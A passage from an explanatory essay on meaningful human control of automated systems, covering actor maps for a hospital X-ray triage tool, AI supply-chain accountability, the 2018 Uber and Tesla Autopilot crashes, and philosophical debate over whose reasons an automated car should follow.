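| Patients (affected) | "Someone should look at mine soon" | Their own health | Complaints to the hospital | Staff might look again at one X-ray | No authority, and most don't know the software exists |

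The ethics committee's row is the most worrying. Staff X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and these pictures look different from those of patients who can stand. The company used few of them in training, so the software tends to give them low scores. The committee has a written policy that such patients should not wait longer than others. But the policy has no effect on the order of the queue, because the contract doesn't mention bedside X-rays, the threshold is the same for everyone, and staff training doesn't cover them.

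That would be true even if bedside patients did not wait longer, perhaps because a conscientious night shift looks at their X-rays first. The outcome would match the committee's policy by luck, and might stop matching when the shifts changed.

Once the hospital sees the empty cell, it can fill it in several ways. Management could make the company test the software on bedside X-rays. The head of radiology could set a lower threshold for those X-rays or have staff check them all by hand. Someone should then repeat the test, because a new contract clause may not affect the queue.

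An empty channel can be desirable. If the finance office wanted to move private patients up the queue, most people would be glad that it had no way to do so.

### Four checks on the design

A complete map of actors can still describe a badly designed system. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that help check for bad design, with the aim of turning tracking and tracing into something developers can use.

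The system should first have an explicit domain in which it ought to operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions that an automated car can handle, which they call its operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to this domain. A hammer can be used as a weapon, but it ought to be used for hammering nails. The hospital's software can probably produce a score for a child's X-ray, although the regulator has approved it only for adults. Management could also rank radiologists using records of how often each one disagrees with the software, a use nobody intended. The map should include these limits and whatever enforces them, such as code that rejects X-rays of children.

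People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a driver thinks the car is in control while its software relies on the driver, nobody is steering. The hospital may have a less obvious mismatch. The company trained its software to find cancer, but the radiologists may take a flag to mean that an X-ray is urgent. A collapsed lung is also urgent, but the software would leave it at the back of the queue.

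The third property concerns the last column of the table. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The radiologist has authority to overrule any flag. If four minutes isn't enough time to notice the software's mistakes, she has more authority than ability, and it would be unfair to make her responsible for every missed cancer. The hospital could give her more time, or give more of the responsibility to the managers who set that limit.

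Finally, there should be links in both directions between people's decisions and what the software does. Someone who makes a morally important decision should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and after a harm it should be easy to find the decisions that led to it. If a patient's cancer went unnoticed for six weeks, the hospital should be able to find out who chose the threshold, when, and on what evidence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which doesn't explicitly require such records.

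One of their own examples shows how a value can fail to reach a system. An employer buys software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews by their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer hopes to increase diversity, but nothing in the software's training reflects that aim. The developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual evaluations, so it may well favour people who resemble the present staff.

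The researchers developed these four properties through discussion, without testing them on working systems. They consider some degree of each necessary for meaningful human control, but they don't consider all four together sufficient. How much of each is needed depends on the context, and they offer no general threshold.

### Control diagrams and accident maps

Safety engineers drew maps of this kind long before the debate about tracking. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram with downward arrows for control and upward arrows for feedback. Finally, they identify actions that could be unsafe and work out how these might lead to a loss.

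de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, used the method on a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool applies written legal rules and doesn't learn from data. The researchers drew a first map, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms, and asked city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to correct it. City staff added the politicians who commission the tool and approve it before use. Civil society groups added ways to complain, through the data protection authority and the civil courts among others, and asked which body held the software company to account.

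An actor map most needs to borrow the upward arrows. The city's risk assessment recorded no error rates, on the grounds that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If staff also handle complaints one at a time, as de Troya and colleagues think possible, nobody would notice that many people were complaining about the same fault, and the company would not know to correct it. The company might be willing to respond to citizens' reasons, but those reasons would never reach it. The head of radiology in the invented hospital has the same problem. She can change the threshold, but without figures on missed cancers she cannot know that she should.

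The study involved only eight people, six of whom drew on the maps. The researchers did not include the tool's developers because they were mainly interested in the register. So the study is good evidence that a public record can leave out important actors, but it can't show that the corrected map was complete.

Another method, the AcciMap, starts from an accident that has already happened. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen developed it in the 1990s. An AcciMap has layers for government, regulators, company management, staff, and equipment, with arrows showing how decisions at each level contributed to the outcome. This helps investigators look beyond the last person to touch the controls. But an AcciMap covers the causes of only one accident, and the next may involve actors who did not contribute to the first. A hospital that wants to prevent harm therefore also needs a map of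 how things normally work.

### Supply chains and information flows

Safety diagrams work best when the analyst can find all the parts, but many parts of an AI system belong to other companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes exam-monitoring software that was sold to universities and repackaged a facial recognition service from Amazon. A student who wanted to challenge its results might know only that the university was involved. The paper uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor can't see the rest of the supply chain. Companies generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often little about anyone further away.

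*Decision Provenance* (2018) proposed tracking how data moves between systems to reveal which organisations are involved. This can turn up actors that nobody thought to list. But the organisations involved may change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a video service that sends pictures to a second company only when it detects a face. A map based only on uses where the service detected no face would leave that company out.

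Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 major AI model providers, they used a language model to extract relationships from over 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 actors. The data can show indirect connections, such as ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service. When the researchers checked 50 random entries by hand, 45 were correct in every respect they examined. One had the wrong status for a relationship, and they could not verify the other four.

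This suggests that the links on the map are mostly real, but it doesn't show how many are missing. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their search favours companies close to the large model providers. A map like this could help a hospital find out who stands behind its supplier. But it mainly records who provides, funds or owns what, and has no column for the values each organisation is meant to serve. It also mainly maps organisations, so it would rarely identify the person the tracing condition requires.

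Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, look more closely at a single decision. They represent it as a network of pieces of information and the steps, carried out by people or machines, that turn one piece into another. Analysts sketch the process with the people involved, refine the sketch, and assign an actor to every step. They then look for possible errors, trace whom these could harm, and compare each actor's formal responsibilities with its actual influence.

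The analysts tried this on recruitment software that a municipality was considering. The software interviewed applicants by chat, scored their answers and ranked them. The supplier said it only supported recruiters, who made the decisions. But recruiters could not edit the scores, and with many applicants they might not have time to read all the answers. Accepting the ranking was much easier than challenging it. The analysts also found that human assessors working for the supplier sometimes did the scoring and that recruiters could not tell when, so a map with one row for "the software" would have left out those assessors.

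The same software could leave recruiters with more or less control, depending on where in the hiring process the municipality used it. If it only filtered out unsuitable applicants at the start, recruiters would still make the later judgements themselves. If it replaced the video interviews and produced the shortlist, they would choose from a list without the information they needed to question it. The map therefore needs to be drawn for each customer, not just once for each product.

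Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation to its hiring process. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that took part in the study and earned money from the assessment. The information-flow method's networks contain no loops by definition, so a single network can't represent complaints that lead a company to change its software, but a control diagram can. The information-flow method is better than a control diagram at finding the exact step where someone's judgement enters or drops out, and an analyst could use it to examine one row of an actor map in detail.

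### Where the map should stop

An analyst who kept tracing suppliers could put almost anyone on the map. The hospital's software needs electricity, and the company that made the X-ray machines needed steel. Cobbe and colleagues point out that not every supplier is responsible for the outcome, and that some provide only supporting services that don't meaningfully affect it. They suggest paying less attention to parts of the supply chain that someone could replace without changing the outcome.

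Who belongs on the map depends on which result one has in mind. The hospital could move its software to another company's servers without changing the order of any X-rays. The server company can probably stay off the map if the worry is that the software will miss cancers in some groups of patients, but it belongs near the top if the worry is that a breakdown will delay every X-ray for two days. This is a good reason to start as safety engineers do, by listing the harms to prevent, and then to include the actors whose reasons could make a real difference to at least one of them.

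Influence over the software may still be too narrow a criterion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The maker of the portable X-ray machine has no control over the ranking, but it deserves a row because it may know that its pictures confuse this kind of software and be able to warn hospitals. The paper also points out that some risks come from how several companies' products interact rather than from any one company's decision. Testing each part separately won't find these risks, so the hospital should also test the whole system whenever a part changes.

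The map will often stop because the analyst can't trace the actors any further. Entering "unknown company that labelled the training images" is better than leaving the row out. The hospital can then ask its supplier for the name, or decide not to buy software with such a gap in its history.

### People the system affects

Patients belong on the map even though they control almost nothing, because their reasons may still be relevant. A pedestrian doesn't control an approaching car, but the car should respond to her interest in staying alive. Including patients doesn't imply that they share the blame, because under the third of the four design properties, someone with no authority over a system can't be responsible for it.

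Leaving affected people off the map would also hide some of the most important failures. In the invented table, only the patients' row shows that a complaint can lead staff to look again at one X-ray without ever reaching the people who could change the ranking. Similarly, two people interviewed for the recruitment study had been through the software's interview as applicants elsewhere, and had not realised that the chat program asking the questions was separate from the program scoring the answers. The supplier's own staff would have had little reason to notice this.

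It is harder to decide who should speak for the people a system affects. de Troya and colleagues invited ombudsmen and civil society groups, partly because people who know that a system has harmed them often need legal or technical help to make their case. No benefit claimants drew on the maps. The ombudsmen's staff contributed the least, and one of them said that their work was about "the human interest", whereas the map was about systems. Another observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. Representatives may know the complaints procedure much better than claimants do, but they haven't had to live without the benefit payments.

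Affected people don't all want the same thing, either. A patient with a possible cancer wants the software to flag more X-rays, while one with a broken rib may wait longer if it does. A single row for "patients" hides this conflict, so the hospital should split the row wherever a change that helps some patients would harm others.

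## What does the map show about fatal crashes of automated cars?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents. The investigators could reconstruct the crash in great detail because the car recorded its sensor data and a camera filmed Vasquez.

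### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
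| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
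| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. She was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It then treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still or moving along the next lane. The engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

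Other people at Uber did expect pedestrians to jaywalk. Operators told investigators that they often met jaywalkers, and the company trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company used what it knew about pedestrians in Tempe to train its operators, but did not build it into the software's predictions.

The software also limited braking to 0.71 g, although the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than the limit, the software waited one second, which gave it time to rule out a false alarm and gave the operator time to take over. It didn't alert her that it was waiting. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

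By a rough calculation, immediate full braking would have made the impact much slower, even allowing for a short delay while the brakes took hold. When the wait began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) stops a car from that speed in about 21 metres (v²/2a).

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute the crash to a technical failure in the sensing system. That is misleading, because the system reported no sensor faults during the trip and the radar detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away. The failures were in how the software interpreted the sensor data and in what its designers allowed it to do in response. These failures trace back to Uber's engineers, who had reasons for their choices, whereas an investigator might have traced a broken sensor to a supplier.

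### The protections that Uber removed

The engineers worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for nothing. This concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times over the previous 18 months, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these collisions followed hard braking.

Holding off would have been less dangerous if another system had been ready to brake. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph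 in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy and also found that a standard Volvo could avoid it or hit it much more slowly. Uber solved the compatibility problem within nine months of the crash.

With Volvo's braking off, avoiding a crash depended on the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it removed the second person, which allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she stopped paying attention.

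Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She had completed three weeks of training and knew the rule against phones. But she had also ridden the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and research in aviation and other industries has consistently found that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency.

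In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Yet supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras inside the cars, and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague. The investigators found no sign that anyone had watched Vasquez's videos. The company had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

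### The actors and their reasons

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's map of the crash, Uber tested not-yet-safe features on public roads to develop its technology, and Arizona's authorities allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. The investigators' findings make a more detailed map possible.

| Actor | Reason | Channel | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
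| Vasquez | Follow a show while the car drove itself | Steering wheel and brake | An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften it |
| Uber's engineers | Avoid violent reactions to false alarms | Code | In Uber's simulation, software from six months later braked in time |
| Uber's managers | Run more test cars | Staffing and supervision | Uber later restored the second operator and added a camera that reports inattention at once, but nobody can know whether these would have saved Herzberg |
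| Volvo | Prevent its systems from interfering with Uber's | A design that let Uber's software switch them off | Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track test |
| Arizona's authorities | Attract technology companies | Permission to test | The governor suspended Uber's permission eight days after the crash, but Uber had already stopped |

The evidence is strongest for the engineers, because someone could rerun the crash with different software. It is weaker for the state. Arizona did not require an application to test a car with an operator inside, and a stricter state might have insisted on a second person or a plan for keeping operators attentive. Pennsylvania later made a second operator one of two options for faster tests, and every company testing there used two operators. That suggests a state can influence how companies staff their cars, though Pennsylvania's scheme was voluntary and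 the companies may have had their own reasons. Arizona's motive is also somewhat doubtful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite the NTSB for it, but the NTSB describes the state's rules without establishing why officials chose them.

A single row for "Uber" would hide the most important relationship on the map, between the engineers who delayed the car's braking and the managers who put only one operator in the car. The engineers' decision was justifiable only if an attentive person was ready to take over, and the managers' decision only if the car was reasonably safe when the operator looked away. Each group weakened the protection the other relied on, and it was nobody's job to consider the two decisions together.

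Herzberg also belongs on the map. Her wish to cross safely could affect the car only through its sensors or through Vasquez. The investigators noted that she was crossing illegally and had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgement. But a system that tests cars in a city has to respond to pedestrians who make mistakes.

### Prosecuting the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against complacency, all because of its poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

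Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as Houck notes in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which an Arizona court can later reduce to a misdemeanour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci wrote in 2021 that the legal process considered her negligent and liable for the death, but she was still awaiting trial then. Because of her later plea, no jury ever decided the homicide charge.

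This may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even though she had limited control over what it did, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Elish when they warn against scapegoating, in which people take the blame without having had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong.

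Vasquez fits this description only in part. She could have put her phone away, and if she had, she would probably have had time to brake. Complacency may explain why her attention drifted, but it is a poor excuse for streaming a show. Her case would be much closer to Elish's idea if she had been staring at the road in a daze after an uneventful hour.

On the other hand, Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and then removed the colleague who might have helped her. The software sounded its alarm a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. She can deserve some blame and still have taken blame that belonged to others. The criminal case could not settle how much of the blame was theirs, because she was the only defendant.

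### A car that obeyed its driver

Two years before the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had behaved as its limited abilities allowed, and that the driver had not been monitoring it despite several warnings to take the wheel. The NTSB found that the causes included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

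In one sense, this driver was in control until the end. The car would have slowed if he had braked and turned if he had steered, and it drove itself because he had set it to. It responded to all of his proximal reasons, the ones closest to its individual movements. But it failed to respond to a more distal reason, his wish to reach his destination safely. Its sensors didn't recognise the lorry. The car also didn't detect that he was in no position to intervene. If it had, it could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

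The same is true of an old car with no automation, which will also hit a lorry if its driver stops paying attention. But the driver of an old car knows that he must steer it himself to arrive safely. Autopilot let the Tesla driver hand the steering to software that could not fully take over the purpose behind it, which was to get him there safely. The philosophers who devised the proximity scale conclude that the remedy may be more automation, since a car that could recognise lorries and inattentive drivers would respond better to what its driver wanted.

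This makes sense as a point about tracking, but the Tempe crash suggests that better automation can make people less attentive. A car that handles more situations may therefore leave its driver less prepared for those it can't handle. The improvement must be large enough to make up for this, or the car must be able to stop safely without help.

It is also unclear whether the Tesla driver understood his role. The name "Autopilot" may have encouraged him to expect too much, and he may have had too little practice to know how quickly his attention would fade. If so, the system also had a problem with the tracing condition, because the company knew the software's limits but left the responsibility to a driver who did not know them.

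### The Florida verdict

A jury considered a similar question after an April 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On August 1, 2025, the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025).

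The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and the rest to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million to compensate the victims and $200 million in punitive damages. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla in the case, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

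Tesla argued that McGee had accepted responsibility "from day one", in a statement quoted in Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. The company also maintains that the car had no design defect. The victims' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, agreed that responsibility was shared, but accused Tesla of misrepresenting what Autopilot could do and deploying it recklessly, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. Both sides could therefore accept that McGee had been careless, but they disagreed about whether Tesla was also responsible.

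The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's view that Autopilot contributed to the crash (Bolado, *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

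Vasquez faced a criminal charge, which concerned her own conduct, while the Florida victims brought a civil claim, in which a jury can divide fault between a person and a company. Uber settled, so no civil jury divided the fault for Herzberg's death. The two cases therefore do not show that the law has become better at recognizing fault beyond the driver's.

### Control and blame

The investigators' evidence can show that an actor had a control role, whether or not anyone thinks the actor did wrong. For example, the car would have behaved differently if Uber's engineers had allowed the software to brake sooner. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, so its distinction between a probable cause and a contributing factor is not a ranking of guilt.

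Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further. They think it fair to attribute some "prima facie" moral culpability to Uber and to Arizona's authorities, meaning culpability that a good enough explanation could remove. Both therefore owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an account of their reasons, they add. This second claim is easier to accept, because a government that opens its roads to experiments should be able to explain why, even if it did nothing wrong.

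Making a harm possible is weak evidence of culpability, since Arizona made the crash possible by building the road as well as by allowing the tests. Its decision to allow them looks worse if officials knew, or should have known, that companies were relying on a single bored operator, and better if they had good reason to trust Uber's precautions. The case against Uber's managers is stronger because they had already caught 18 operators using phones. An actor map can record such knowledge in its column for ability, but someone still has to judge what a reasonable manager would have done with it.

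The Florida jury's percentages can also mislead as a measure of moral blame. Shares of fault in a lawsuit have to add up to 100 percent, so a larger share for the company means a smaller one for the driver. But one person's moral blame need not reduce another's. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff together, each may deserve as much blame as someone who did it alone. Similarly, finding that Uber's managers were reckless would not make Vasquez's decision to stream a show any more excusable.

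People who agree on every row of the map may also disagree about blame, because they differ on how much risk to strangers is acceptable in road tests of cars that might eventually save lives. Someone who thinks the tests should wait until the car can handle jaywalkers will blame Uber for putting it on the road at all, while someone who thinks they were worth the risk may blame the company only for removing the second operator and failing to watch the first.

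## Whose reasons should the system follow when the actors disagree?

A map of actors lists their reasons without ranking them. It may show that a driver's wish to go faster and a speed limit can both influence a car, but not which of them should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested that engineers could also use the proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does, to decide between them. As an example, they gave a policy with two rules:

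1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Of the reasons that are left, respond to the most proximal.

The first rule ranks laws and general values above personal plans, and personal plans above immediate intentions such as turning the wheel. The second rule lets the driver do as she likes unless a more distal reason conflicts with it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that this policy seems to favour safety over individual freedom, and that a different policy could favour freedom over safety.

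### Lucy and John

Two stories illustrate the policy. Lucy is driving home on a foggy winter night. Her car has an autopilot, but she is wary of technology and prefers to steer. None of the more distal reasons conflicts with that preference, so the car lets her. Then she approaches a wrecked car in her lane that she can't see. Her most proximal reason, to keep going straight, now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the car would have followed the same policy and not let her steer at all.

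John reaches the wreck at around the same time, heading home after a long day at work with the autopilot on. His car drives slowly around it and starts to pull over. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The wheel comes loose in his hands and the pedals stop working. The car parks with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services, while a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help. The legal duty to rescue prevails over his plan to go home because it is the more distal reason.

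If engineers reversed the first rule so that the more proximal reason always took priority, John would drive away. Lucy would hit the wreck, because the car would follow her steering rather than her plan to get home safely. The reverse policy gives drivers more freedom from other people, but it can also defeat their own goals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a milder alternative that would give priority to only some proximal reasons.

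The stories differ in a way that neither policy takes into account. Lucy's conflict is between two of her own reasons, and she would presumably be grateful to the engineers afterwards, whereas John's is between his reasons and those of strangers. Someone could consistently want a car that saves Lucy from her mistake but lets John leave, perhaps after it has called an ambulance. To build such a car, engineers would have to know who holds each reason as well as how distal it is. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim that a car should respond to some of its driver's distal reasons and some of other people's, but they say they are not necessarily campaigning for cars that make people stop and help.

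### When the distal reason is a bad law

Now suppose a government has forbidden anyone to help members of a persecuted minority, and the injured driver is one of them. This time John wants to stop, but the law is more distal than his wish, so the car drives on.

| Case | The more distal reason wins | The more proximal reason wins |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy can't see the wreck | The car swerves around it | The car hits it |
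| John wants to leave, but the law requires him to help | The car stops | The car leaves |
| John wants to help, but an unjust law forbids it | The car leaves | The car stops |

The policy goes wrong in the last case because a reason's distance from the car's movements has nothing to do with whether it is a good reason. A defender could reply that moral values are even more distal than laws, so compassion should prevail. But the scale places laws, social norms and values together at the far end, and those values are the ones a society actually holds. A society that passed such a law may well hold values that support it. If the defender means the values a society ought to hold, she is no longer ranking reasons by their distance.

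An unjust law is worse when the car enforces it, because John can't break the law and risk the penalty, as the driver of an ordinary car can. This is an argument for letting drivers override a law unless doing so would put someone in immediate danger. Under that rule, however, the first John could probably leave the injured behind, and the courts would have to deal with him later.

Most conflicts with the law are less dramatic. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty for the moment, and the passenger has an important meeting. Under the two rules, the car must stay behind the cyclist until the line ends. The experts consistently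 put safety first but were more flexible about traffic law. Suryana and colleagues propose that a car may depart from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine important values.

One expert thought that a car should keep up with the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit, if driving more slowly would be more dangerous, but that it should obey the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them. Speed limits and roundabout rules are about equally distal, so this expert must have been judging them by what obedience would achieve. Another warned that a car that gave priority to zero risk might never move. The first rule has the same problem, because every trip adds a little risk, and if any added risk counts as a conflict with road safety, the car can't go anywhere. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, because the scale doesn't set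 a threshold.

Two-thirds of the experts were academics, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, so their views are weak evidence of what the public would accept. They do show that people who know the subject well don't rank reasons by distance alone. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) similarly reports that strict rule-following led a car to neglect other people's reasons. Its software can detect when a car's behaviour no longer fits those reasons, but the paper leaves the question of what the car should do when the reasons conflict to future work. Engineers could give each reason a numerical weight, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

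### Veluwenkamp's argument

In the original story, John knew that he ought to help, but he was moved by his wish to go home. He had a normative reason to stop and a motivating reason to drive on. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, which on one influential view is a belief together with a desire. In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that the tracking condition doesn't specify which kind of reason a system should track. Most of the people who had developed the condition wrote about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

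People can also think they have a normative reason when they don't. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Such mistakes can happen anywhere on the proximity scale. A driver may be wrong about whether the next exit leads home or whether an early night will help her at work.

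Veluwenkamp's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The tracking condition concerns normative reasons, not motivating ones.
2. If normative reasons are the same for everyone, none of them belongs to one person rather than another.
3. If none of them belongs to a particular person, the fact that a system tracks them can't show whose reasons it follows, and so can't show who is responsible for what it does.
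4. Therefore, tracking can help to attribute responsibility only if some normative reasons are relative to particular people.

He defends the first premise by appealing to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, from which the tracking condition comes. Someone with a drug addiction takes another dose because she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it. She responds well to her motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop, such as the chance of a better life. The theory must therefore concern normative reasons, and so must any account of control that relies on it.

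Kozlovski doubts that a system should track normative reasons alone. He imagines a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, planning to gamble away a child's college fund. It seems wrong for the car to refuse, even though the trip is a terrible idea. But it seems right for a car to refuse when someone tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. One could reply that an adult's decision about where to go is itself a normative reason to take her there, and that she has no such authority over someone else's flowers. But the college fund doesn't concern only the gambler, so the reply leaves open how much a bad decision should count. Kozlovski adds that neither tracking only normative reasons nor using the proximity scale helps when good reasons favour neither option.

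An example helps explain the second premise. Suppose a man has a reason to drive to see his mother. If the reason is that his visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, he has an equally strong reason to visit anyone else who would enjoy it as much, and so does everyone else who could make such a visit. Philosophers call this reason agent-neutral, where an "agent" is anyone who acts. If the reason is that she is his mother, it is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't share it. Classical utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most happiness, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many other philosophers think at least a large number are.

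To support the third premise, Veluwenkamp imagines an automated car whose operators and designers all have reasons that bear on what it should do. If these reasons are agent-neutral, the two groups share them, so the car's response to those reasons can't show which group is responsible for a crash. He thinks an account of meaningful human control should show this. Similarly, if a weapon that always chose the option with the fewest casualties killed someone unjustly, we couldn't tell from its worthy aim who was responsible. An actor map could have the same problem. Everyone involved with the invented hospital's X-ray software has a reason to want it to find cancers early, so if the analyst recorded only agent-neutral reasons, she could write the same ones in every row.

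Veluwenkamp describes three possible solutions. Supporters of the theory could deny that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with many moral theories. They could say that tracking concerns motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. The third option, which he prefers, is to stop using tracking to attribute responsibility and use the tracing condition instead, which requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

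An actor map would still be useful if everyone had the same reason, because people differ in their ability to act on it. Only the head of radiology can change the threshold at which the software flags an X-ray, so she may be responsible for a bad threshold even though everyone had a reason to want a better one. The map's entries for channels, ability and authority can show this without showing whose reason it was.

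### A reply based on roles

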